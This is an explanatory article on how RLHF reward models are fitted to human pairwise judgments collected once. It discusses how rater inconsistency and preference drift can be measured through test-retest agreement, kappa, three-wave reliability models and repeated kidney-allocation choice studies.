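# Unstable human judgments and reward models trained on them once

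## How a reward model is made from one round of human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down a rule for, such as the warmth of a reply or the clarity of an explanation. Human raters mostly make comparisons, choosing the better of two outputs. Developers fit a reward model to a large set of these comparisons so that it can score any output, then train another model to produce outputs that score well.

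Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, Stiennon and colleagues to summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, treats the InstructGPT recipe as canonical: teach a language model to answer questions, fit a reward model to human preferences, then optimise the language model against the reward model. ChatGPT made the approach famous soon after.

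Raters usually make each comparison once. Developers collect these judgments over a limited period, then keep them fixed and may train on them many times. But people who see the same pair again often choose differently, and their opinions and standards can shift over months or years. Whether this matters for the finished model depends on how developers use the choices.

### One comparison, from the rater to the trained model

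*Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's 2026 course on RLHF shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots in February 2025. Poem A uses neat couplets to describe a fish that expects new joys every day. Poem B rhymes more loosely and focuses on the fish's three-second memory. There is no answer key for choosing between them. Suppose a rater reads both on a Tuesday afternoon and picks A.

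A rater's choice may record more detail than training will use. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle; Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points and no tie, which forced raters to lean one way. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic still reduced those eight points to a binary signal for its reward model. The training label is therefore the same whether a rater found one response slightly better than the other or far better.

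The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the stored data:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i,\, y_i^{+},\, y_i^{-})\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. The entry for Tuesday's choice consists of the request for a poem, then poem A, then poem B. The same textbook points out that raters judge under instructions, in a cultural setting and often under time pressure, but the triple has no field for any of this. It also has no field for the date, the rating session or whether the rater would choose A again. Learning whether the rater would choose A again would require showing the same pair a second time, which takes rater time that could go to a new comparison.

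Next comes the fit. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and an answer. The most common kind links these numbers to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

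The left side is the chance that a rater picks A over B. When the scores are equal, it is 50%. A lead of 1.1 points for A raises it to 75%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Economists call this formula binary logit.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of this loss over all the stored triples:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

If the model scores poem A 1.1 higher than poem B, the loss on Tuesday's choice of poem A is 0.29. If it scores poem B 1.1 higher, the loss is 1.39. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model had assigned to the answer the rater rejected, so training pushes the scores most on choices the model had given a low probability.

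Only the difference between two scores enters either formula, so adding 100 to the scores of both poems leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, shows that the likelihood depends only on differences within one prompt, so the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. So a poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1. An answer is also not necessarily good because it was chosen. Lambert observes that it may only be less incorrect than the other, and that every answer offered may be wrong.

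*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers RLHF in passing, explains that minimising the loss moves the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the data. If raters picked A on 75 of 100 occasions, the loss for that pair is lowest when the gap between the two scores is about 1.1. But the goldfish pair has only one entry, so its observed win rate is 100%, and the loss on that entry alone keeps falling however wide the gap grows. In practice, the gap stays smaller because the same parameters must also score thousands of other pairs, and because developers commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The reward model's probability for the two poems is therefore inferred from many people's choices about many texts, and nobody has measured how often this rater would pick A.

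In the last stage developers train a chat model, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the policy and write as $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The model writes several poems for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the wording of the high-scoring ones more likely. The second term penalises moving away from the model's starting version, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. Raters have no part in this stage. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces the score with the chat model's own probabilities. DPO minimises a loss of the same form on the same triples, so it depends on the same record.

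### Random choices around scores that do not move

The Bradley-Terry model allows a rater to judge the same pair differently on different occasions, for example by picking A three times out of four. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by treating the difference between the two scores as random, with a logistic distribution centred on $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$. Each time the rater compares the pair, she in effect draws a difference from that distribution and picks A if it is above zero. The formula above gives the probability of a positive draw.

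In *Position*, a paper on whether rater responses reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that many inconsistent judgments reflect weak but quantifiable preferences, as when a rater picks A in 75% of contexts. They think training on such a preference can be defensible. They object that reward models of this type do not distinguish this rater from one who has no opinion, or from one whose answers depend on surface wording or the order of presentation.

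The Bradley-Terry model allows individual judgments to vary at random, but its score $r(x,y)$ does not depend on time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model therefore treats the process behind the data as stationary. The paper instead writes the score as $r(x,y,t)$ and adds a time stamp $t_i$ to every stored triple.

Missing timestamps can hide a change in preference. Suppose raters make 200 choices between the two poems, spread evenly over a year. In one case, raters are evenly split all year. In another, everyone picks A until the end of June and B from July on. Without dates, both cases come to 100 choices for A and 100 for B, so the best fit for both gives the poems equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of choosing A. In the second case, that prediction is wrong every day. Son and colleagues note more generally that, under a stationary model,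 a change of preference looks like label noise.

The assumption that raters' preferences stay fixed may do little harm over a short collection period. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as weekly batches over about six weeks, and few people's taste in poetry will reverse in that time. But the buyer narrows the goals and method during the first weeks and expects to discard more of the early batches, so the task can change even while the raters' tastes stay the same. The interval between collection and use is longer. In his lecture, Lambert says that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which he identifies as a problem for the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

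### Four things that can vary with time

A reversed choice can have several origins, and they call for different responses. Four kinds of variation matter for a reward model.

| What varies | Example | Effect on a Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice noise: answers vary while the underlying view stays the same | A rater who slightly favours poem A picks A on Monday, B on Tuesday and A again on Wednesday. | The random draw already covers it. |
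| Preferences: a lasting change in what the rater favours | After a year of reading chatbot verse, a rater has tired of couplets and now regularly picks B. | The true gap moves, and undated data mix the old gap with the new one. |
| Standard: the level of quality the rater requires before calling an answer acceptable | A rater still prefers A to B but no longer thinks either poem good enough to use. | None, as long as raters only compare. |
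| Who the raters are | A company replaces its paid contractors with users of its app, who like B better. | The fitted gap moves although no individual has changed. |

If a rater picks A in March and B in September, the reversal alone does not show whether their answers are noisy or their preference has changed. Either would lower repeat agreement, the share of comparisons on which a rater makes the same choice in two sittings. Several answers from both March and September would help to tell the two apart.

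Comparisons between two answers don't reveal a change in a rater's standard. Suppose a rater accepts an answer when its score exceeds some threshold $c$. Her choice between answers A and B depends on $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, which doesn't include $c$, so raising the threshold doesn't change her choices. It does affect her ratings when she judges one answer at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a thumb up or down. Many products collect these single-answer ratings.

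Son and colleagues list a change in the audience as one cause of drift, alongside new information, social influence and cultural trends. Its effect can be large. If contractors pick poem A 90% of the time and app users pick it 30% of the time, a pool with 60% contractors picks A in 66% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.66 between the two poems' scores. With 40% contractors, the figure drops to 54% and the gap to 0.16. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference. They yield one score that depends partly on how the developer sampled the raters.

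### Where human comparisons enter training now

RLHF is now one stage among several. Reinforcement learning on automatically checkable or rubric-graded tasks has also become standard, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion separately and combines the results into a reward. Rubrics can also depend on preference data, since *C2* (2026) trains its rubric generator using only binary preferences.

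NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses human judgments in a separate RLHF stage, after training with checkable rewards and AI judges on mathematics, code, tool use and long documents. The reward model for this stage learns from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, along with some of the votes that visitors to the Arena website cast between pairs of chatbot answers and some synthetic safety data. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, it reasons in text about two answers, rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 to 6. In training, it loses reward for every point by which it misses the stored values. The report calls those values ground truth, so the snapshot stays fixed under this method too. Because the snapshot includes ratings of single answers, a change in the raters' standard could now affect the fit.

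*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data for its own RLHF stage three months later. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a reward model instead picks the best of several candidate answers, and the chat model then learns by imitating the chosen answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) largely keeps this method for chat, with answers from newer models. It is harder to establish how much other developers still rely on people, because, according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Lambert also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

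## How to measure whether a rater is consistent over time

Researchers can show a rater some of the same comparisons again and measure her consistency in several ways. She can score 86% by one measure and 76% by another.

### Repeat agreement, response stability and kappa

The simplest measure is repeat agreement, the share of choices that match across two sittings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their stored personal details. Ten raters came back after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

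To see what such a figure implies, suppose a rater picks poem A with a fixed probability $p$ each time she sees the pair, and her second answer does not depend on her first. The two answers match if she picks A twice, which has probability $p^2$, or B twice, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. Her expected repeat agreement $a$ is therefore

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.8$, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, so a rater who favours A in four sittings out of five agrees with herself only about two times in three. With $p = 0.86$, the result is 76%. Guessing gives 50%, so 68% is nearer to guessing than it looks. For a rater who favours A, we can also calculate $p$ from the repeat agreement $a$ using $p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\big)$.

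Response stability needs more than two answers to be of much use. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to twenty times which of two patients should get a kidney. For each repeated comparison they found the patient a rater chose most often and calculated

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the rater made her most frequent choice}}{\text{times she saw the comparison}}$$

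A rater who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 showings has a response stability of 80%. With two options, the score cannot fall below 50%. Over many showings it approaches the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is also the highest rate at which any model could predict her next answer. The same rater can have 86% response stability, because 14% of her answers depart from her usual choice, and 76% repeat agreement, because two of her answers taken at random differ 24% of the time.

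The formula for $a$ does not give an exact conversion for averages over several comparisons. Suppose a rater is certain about half of the comparisons and picks her favourite 72% of the time on the rest. Her average response stability is again 86%, but her repeat agreement is 80%. Because the formula curves upwards, repeat agreement at a given average stability is higher when the comparisons vary more in stability.

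Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. A rater who picks A five times and then B five times scores 50%, as does one who alternates between A and B, even though the first pattern suggests a preference change and the second suggests choice noise.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were independent. It depends on how often the rater gave each answer in each sitting. If A and B are arbitrary labels and each wins about half the time, $e$ is 0.5 and kappa reduces to $2a - 1$. The table applies this to raters with different values of $p$, assuming that their favourite is A on half the comparisons and B on the other half.

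| Chance of picking the favourite | Bradley-Terry score gap | Repeat agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 63% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 86% | 1.82 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 91% | 0.81 |

When one answer dominates, kappa can be zero or undefined even if raters agree on almost every item. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes two raters who each read 100 posts. One marks a single post as hate speech and the other marks none. They agree on 99 posts, but chance alone would also produce 99% agreement, so kappa is zero. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters agreed on all 400 judgments of whether a person's stated preference still held. Kappa was undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero when both raters give a single answer throughout. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins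 and colleagues, 2025) avoids the undefined case in its own kappa-type measure by counting zero divided by zero as 1.

The same arithmetic applies to one rater in two sittings, and it makes kappa depend on what the labels mean. If A always stands for the newer of two chatbots, and a rater has an 80% chance of picking it on every comparison, her repeat agreement and chance agreement are both 68%, so her kappa is zero. If she instead has an 80% chance of picking the newer chatbot on half the comparisons and the older one on the other half, her repeat agreement is still 68%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and her kappa rises to 0.36. Her choices are equally noisy in both cases. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of answers that went to each option.

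None of these measures shows whether a consistent answer is correct. In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, a study of the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), Smith and Stephenson object to defining reliability as consistency because people can repeat a false answer. For example, a rater who misreads the instructions and always picks the longer poem has perfect repeat agreement.

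### Why two sittings cannot separate noise from change

Repeat agreement alone can't separate noisy choices from changed preferences. Suppose many raters judge the two goldfish poems in March and again in September, and 68% choose the same poem both times. This could happen if nobody's preference changed and each rater picks her favourite with probability 0.8 each time. It could also happen if raters always pick their favourite and 32% of them changed which poem they prefer. If as many switched from A to B as from B to A, the totals for each poem would be the same in both months and wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. Many mixtures of noise and change would also produce 68%, because one observed figure isn't enough to determine two unknown quantities.

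According to Smith and Stephenson, the fundamental problem of the test-retest design is that it is hard to tell measurement error from real change in a rater's views. The problem affects repeat agreement and also the correlation between two sittings, which survey researchers use more often. Rudinger and Rietz (1993) point out in *Und mal wieder* that a correlation of 0.60 can mean precise measurement of views that changed a good deal, or poor measurement of views that barely changed.

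A more detailed model of labelling does not by itself separate a lasting change in a rater's preferences from temporary noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into three parts: item difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies, and situational noise from causes such as fatigue or hunger. Only the situational part varies between trials in the paper's basic equation, so a lasting preference change would fall into the same term as the effect of a bad night's sleep.

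### Comparing repeats within a session and across sessions

One way to separate choice noise from change over time is to show a rater the same comparison twice in one session and again in a later session. Preferences have little time to change within an hour, so disagreement within the session mostly measures choice noise. Any additional disagreement between sessions suggests that something changed in the interval. Cronbach (1947), in *Test "Reliability": Its Meaning and Determination*, drew the underlying distinction for psychological tests. He separated a test's hypothetical correlation with itself from the stability of its scores from trial to trial, and warned that the two coefficients are not interchangeable.

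Let $W$ be repeat agreement within a session and $X$ repeat agreement across two sessions. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of raters reverse their preference in between and hold the new one as strongly as the old. The raters who did not switch still agree with themselves at rate $W$. Those who switched now match their earlier answer only when noise gets in the way, which happens at rate $1 - W$. This gives

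$$X = (1-c)\,W + c\,(1-W), \qquad c = \frac{W - X}{2W - 1}$$

If raters agree with themselves 83.3% of the time within a session and 80% across sessions, $c$ is 0.05, meaning that one rater in twenty has switched. Choice noise accounts for most of the inconsistency.

The calculation assumes that nobody's preference changes during a session, that raters are equally noisy in every session, and that memory of the first answer in a session does not influence the second. A passing mood can also distort the result. A rater who is irritable all Tuesday may dislike cheerful poems both times she sees them that day and like them again on Friday. Her answers agree within the session but not across sessions, so the formula counts her mood as a preference change. Repeating the comparisons at several intervals helps distinguish moods from lasting changes. If agreement drops between Tuesday and Friday but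 is no lower a month later, moods are more likely the cause. Lasting changes would make agreement keep falling as the interval grows.

In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues repeated six comparisons twice in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Keswani and colleagues did the same for up to five sessions. Both datasets therefore contain repeats within a session and repeats across sessions. The response stability score pools the two, so it does not by itself separate noise from change in a rater's judgments.

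### Three waves

The sociologist David Heise published another solution in 1969 in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation*. It requires the same people to answer the same question in three sittings, which survey researchers call waves. R Documentation's *heise* page describes a statistical software function that does the calculation.

The method estimates two quantities. Reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between their views. Stability, $s$, is the correlation between people's real views at one wave and at another. Noise weakens every observed correlation by the same factor however long the interval, while change builds up from one interval to the next. If $r_{12}$ is the observed correlation between the first two waves, and so on, then

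$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}}, \qquad s_{23} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}$$

Suppose adjacent waves correlate at 0.60 and the first and last at 0.54. Reliability is then (0.60 × 0.60) / 0.54, or 0.67, and stability is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.90 per interval. If the first and last waves also correlated at 0.60, stability would be 1 and all the inconsistency would be noise, whereas at 0.36 reliability would be 1 and all the inconsistency would be real change.

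For comparisons, one can code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. When each option wins half the time, the correlation between two waves equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the repeat agreement rate. Correlations of 0.60 and 0.54 then correspond to repeat agreement of 80% over one interval and 77% over two. A reliability of 0.67 corresponds to 83.3% agreement if no preferences change, and a stability of 0.90 means that one rater in twenty switches preference per interval. These figures match the within-session example, but this method doesn't require asking any question twice on the same day.

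The estimate depends entirely on the three-point difference between 80% and 77%, so it takes a lot of data. Coenders, Andreenkova and colleagues (1999) warn in *Stability of Three-Wave Simplex Estimates of Reliability* that the reliability estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. Schimmack, in *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), applied the formulas to three waves of an American study of midlife, each about ten years apart. For neuroticism, correlations of 0.78 and 0.80 between adjacent waves and 0.72 between the first and third gave a reliability of 0.87 and a twenty-year stability of 0.83. But even large surveys can produce impossible values. For the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, the first and third waves correlated slightly more than the adjacent ones, so the estimated stability was 1.04, above the maximum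 of 1.

Heise's method assumes that reliability is the same at every wave and that the noise is unrelated across waves. It also assumes that a person's view at the first wave affects her view at the third only through her view at the second. Coenders and colleagues found that even small departures from this last assumption can bias the reliability estimate badly.

One such departure occurs when part of people's views never changes. Suppose this part makes up 40% of the variation in answers, noise makes up 30%, and a part whose correlation halves with each interval makes up the other 30%. Adjacent waves then correlate at 0.55, and the first and third at 0.475. The formulas give a reliability of 0.64 and a stability of 0.86, but the true values are 0.70 and 0.79. Survey evidence suggests that this case is plausible. Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using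 Panel Data*, tested 183 General Social Survey items and found a mixed pattern that fitted settled dispositions better than active updating of beliefs.

Schimmack notes that three waves alone do not provide enough information to check these assumptions. Adding repeats within each wave gives a second estimate of reliability. A mood that lasts one session counts as noise in Heise's method but as change in the within-session comparison, so a gap between the two estimates gives a rough idea of how much moods matter.

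So far, mostly survey researchers have used the three-wave method. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, applied it to the survey's panels, whose members were interviewed three times, two years apart. Fewer than half of the 293 items reached a reliability of 0.70. Subjective items were generally less reliable than factual ones, which matters for reward models because preferences between poems are highly subjective.

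### Design choices that move the number

Raters have more time to change their minds when the gap between sittings is long, but they may remember their earlier answers when it is short. If a rater who would otherwise agree with herself 68% of the time remembers and repeats her first choice on a quarter of the comparisons, her measured agreement rises to 76%, which makes her look noticeably steadier than she is. Memory inflates agreement most for repeats within a session, so noise looks smaller and the drop in agreement between sessions looks larger. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hid raters' earlier choices from them. Boerstler and colleagues mixed the repeats into sessions of 60 comparisons, randomly swapped the two patients between left and right, and shuffled the order in which their features appeared.

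Repeated questioning may also change the views being measured, a problem that survey researchers call panel conditioning. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence of it in at least some of the survey's items. Adding sittings improves the estimate of how much a rater's views change, but may also cause some of that change.

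Swapping left and right when a comparison is repeated disguises the repeat and also keeps position bias from being mistaken for a stable preference. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer has a repeat agreement of 100% if the order stays the same, 0% if it reverses every time and about 50% if it varies at random. With the order reversed, position bias counts as inconsistency, which is the safer error when the aim is to learn what raters think of the texts.

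How ties are counted can change an agreement rate by more than ten percentage points. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), three people and an automated judge gave verdicts on the same 292 pairs of answers. They agreed on 77% and differed on the other 67 pairs. In 47 of those, they disagreed only about whether the gap was wide enough to count as a win. They named opposite winners in the remaining 20, and counting only those as disagreements raises the rate to 93%. Ties also matter when a rater judges the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters could say that two answers were about the same, but in all 75 comparisons behind the 68% figure, the rater had preferred one answer the first time. Agreement was 74% where the rater had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The result therefore depends on the mix of close and easy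 comparisons as well as on the raters.

On finer scales, measured consistency also depends on how close two ratings must be to count as a match. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked raters how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then showed some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Raters gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases (67%) and came within one point in all 24. With only 24 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for exact agreement runs from about 47% to 82%. For the 51 matches out of 75, the interval is still 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because all 75 came from ten people.

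Few repeats per comparison also inflate response stability. A rater who answers by tossing a coin has a true stability of 50%. If she sees a comparison twice, her answers match half the time, so she scores 100% half the time and 50% otherwise, which averages 75%. Her expected score is 66% after six showings, 62% after ten and 59% after twenty. A rater with six showings can therefore look steadier than one with twenty when both are guessing. Repeat agreement does not have this bias, and researchers with many answers to the same comparison can calculate it over every possible pair of answers. If a rater chose A 8 times in 10, 29 of the 45 pairs match, or 64%, slightly less than the 68% the formula gives for 0.8.

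Finally, the people who stay for every session may differ from those who leave. Of the 1,410 participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The published results cover the 404. If their consistency averaged 86% and the other 823 would have averaged 75%, the average for everyone who passed would be 79%. To make up for people who leave long surveys, *Six Alternative Weights that Adjust for Attrition* (Morgan and Lee, 2020) calculates weights that count some of the remaining people more heavily. Such weights can correct only for differences that the survey recorded, and there is no record of how consistent a rater is if she attended only one session.

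## Repeated choices about who should get a kidney

Two teams with several members in common, Boerstler et al. and Keswani et al., asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The choices have the same form as the preference data used to train a reward model, though they don't concern AI outputs, and both teams fitted Bradley-Terry models to the choices. The patients are also easier to analyse than poems because a short list of features describes each one completely. Researchers can therefore estimate how much weight a rater gives to each feature and check whether the weights change.

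### Steady on easy pairs, unsteady on close ones

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for their second. They asked each person to make 600 comparisons over ten sessions, and their results cover only those who answered at least half, which was 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. The six repeated comparisons appeared once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the six and expected people to disagree on the other three.

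The patients in the second study differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. On the three uncontroversial pairs, more than 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and average response stability was between 99.0% and 99.6%. On the three controversial pairs, average stability was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Individual raters' stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 raters gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Stability was higher in the first study, from 90% to 95% on its three supposedly controversial pairs, but only one of those pairs really divided people, and it had the lowest stability.

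A developer who collected each controversial comparison only once would therefore record the choice a rater makes less often about one time in seven. Because raters varied, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, these averages correspond to a repeat agreement of roughly 77% to 82%.

The second study also shows that instability within a rater differs from disagreement between raters. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and patient B 20, but A had a dependent and had waited longer. Raters picked A 53% of the time. If every rater had had a 53% chance of picking A at each showing, average stability over ten to twenty showings would have been about 60%. It was 86%, so most of the split came from people with opposite and fairly settled views. A dataset with one answer per rater would contain the same 53% whether raters had settled views or each had a 53% chance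 of picking A.

Misclicks probably explain little of the instability. Raters in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't explain the instability either. Average stability over all the repeated comparisons was 93.1%, and it stayed between 92% and 93% when the researchers left out answers that took less than three, six or nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, raters took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds against 6 when they kept to it.

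The number of differences between the patients was a poor guide to stability. All five features differed in every controversial pair, but they also all differed in an uncontroversial pair with 99.0% stability. The closeness of the decision mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues used each rater's choices to estimate her feature weights, then added up the weighted features to give each patient a priority score. On the controversial pairs, raters' answers tended to be more stable when the gap between the two scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43).

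### Eight features and rising difficulty

The larger study by Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 people, and its results cover the 404 who had at least three valid sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and the 132 people who completed all five took a little over eight days.

Each patient now had eight features. The researchers designed two of the six repeated pairs so that nearly every feature favoured the same patient. In another two pairs, two features favoured one patient, two favoured the other, and four were equal. The last two pairs were meant to have four features favouring each patient. The table shows one pair of each type.

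| Feature (patient A / patient B) | Few trade-offs | More trade-offs | Most trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 9 / 7 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 40 / 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
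| Past serious crimes | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Weight | Morbidly obese / normal | Obese / normal | Normal / underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% / 3% | 5% / 5% | 2% / 1% |

On average, raters changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so clearly less often on the two pairs with few trade-offs. They changed their answers more often when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, when they spread their weight over more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer.

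Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the instability is not just random noise, because it depends on how people reach their decisions. But random noise should also produce the link with difficulty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices become less predictable as the gap between the options' scores shrinks, so a rater whose views never changed would still change her answers most often on the comparisons she found hard.

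The way the larger study measures difficulty also creates some of the link. If a rater answers at random, her estimated weights are close to zero, and those weights give the two patients in every pair nearly equal scores. Boerstler and colleagues removed this effect by scaling each rater's weights to the same size, and still found that stability fell on close calls. The larger study's definition of difficulty does not include this scaling.

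### Comparing models fitted to different sessions

A few repeated pairs can show that a rater's answers change, but not whether the rater has begun to weigh the features differently. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate logistic model to each rater's 60 choices in each session. They used the models from two sessions to predict 10,000 random comparisons, then corrected the share of matching predictions for chance, much as kappa does. The result, which they call model stability, fell as the time between the sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

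The simulations by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, help interpret this result. Some simulated raters had fixed weights but answered less predictably on close calls. Others answered from weights drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A third kind changed their weights permanently after a certain number of comparisons, by dropping features, adding them or adopting new weights. Only these lasting changes should make models from distant sessions match less well than models from neighbouring ones, since models of the other two kinds of rater would differ by about the same amount however far apart the sessions were.

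The decline with time is better evidence of preference change than the disagreement itself, because estimating eight weights from only 60 choices produces a good deal of disagreement through sampling error alone. If a rater's weights never change and she picks her favourite in 85% of random pairs, the usual large-sample approximation for logistic regression implies that two models, each fitted to 60 of her choices, would give different predictions for about 14% of new pairs (a kappa of 0.73). If she picks her favourite in only 78% of pairs, the models would differ on about 18% (a kappa of 0.63). With so few choices, the true disagreement is probably larger.

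The decline is small. A rank correlation of −0.12 means that the time between sessions accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranking of model stability. Raters getting used to the task could also have produced it. People may answer less consistently in their first session, while they work out what they think about drinking or past crimes, and then settle down. If so, the first session's model would agree less with the others. The first session is in one of the four pairs of neighbouring sessions, but it is also in the only pair that is four sessions apart, so agreement would fall as the gap grew even if nobody's weights changed after the first session.

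Dropout may also explain part of the correlation with time. Only the 132 raters who completed all five sessions could contribute a gap of four sessions, and they may have differed from those who left earlier.

A more direct test would compare agreement within sessions to agreement across sessions. Keswani and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers can make this comparison.

### Four groups of raters

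Keswani and colleagues suspected that people change in different ways. They divided the 404 raters at the median of average response stability and again at the median of total model stability, which gave four groups. For each group they looked at how the importance of the features changed from session to session. If $w_k$ is the share of a rater's decisions that the fitted model attributes to feature $k$, the measure of complexity is the entropy

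$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \ln w_k$$

It is 0 for a rater who uses a single feature and 2.08 for one who gives all eight equal importance.

| Group | Raters | What happened over the sessions | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady models | 147 | Entropy started low and fell | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steady answers, shifting models | 49 | Entropy started higher and fell | The same, with less weight on the second most important feature |
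| Unsteady answers, steady models | 55 | Entropy stayed high | They kept using many features, with little change in how they weighed them |
| Unsteady answers, shifting models | 153 | Entropy was highest and stayed high; feature importance moved a lot | They reweighed the features, took each comparison separately or answered partly at random |

Entropy may have fallen in the first two groups because tired raters looked only at the one or two features they cared about most. Or raters may have learned from practice what they cared about, so that their later choices reflect a better-formed view. Which choices an AI system should follow depends on which explanation is right, but the choices alone are not enough to tell.

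The raters who finished all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these scores and the fitted importance was greatest in the two groups with steady answers. Keswani and colleagues think this is probably because these raters named more features than their choices reflected. Raters who had deliberately ignored most features would presumably have said so, so the mismatch is slight evidence for fatigue or habit. But the difference between the groups was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), and it did not appear when raters ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

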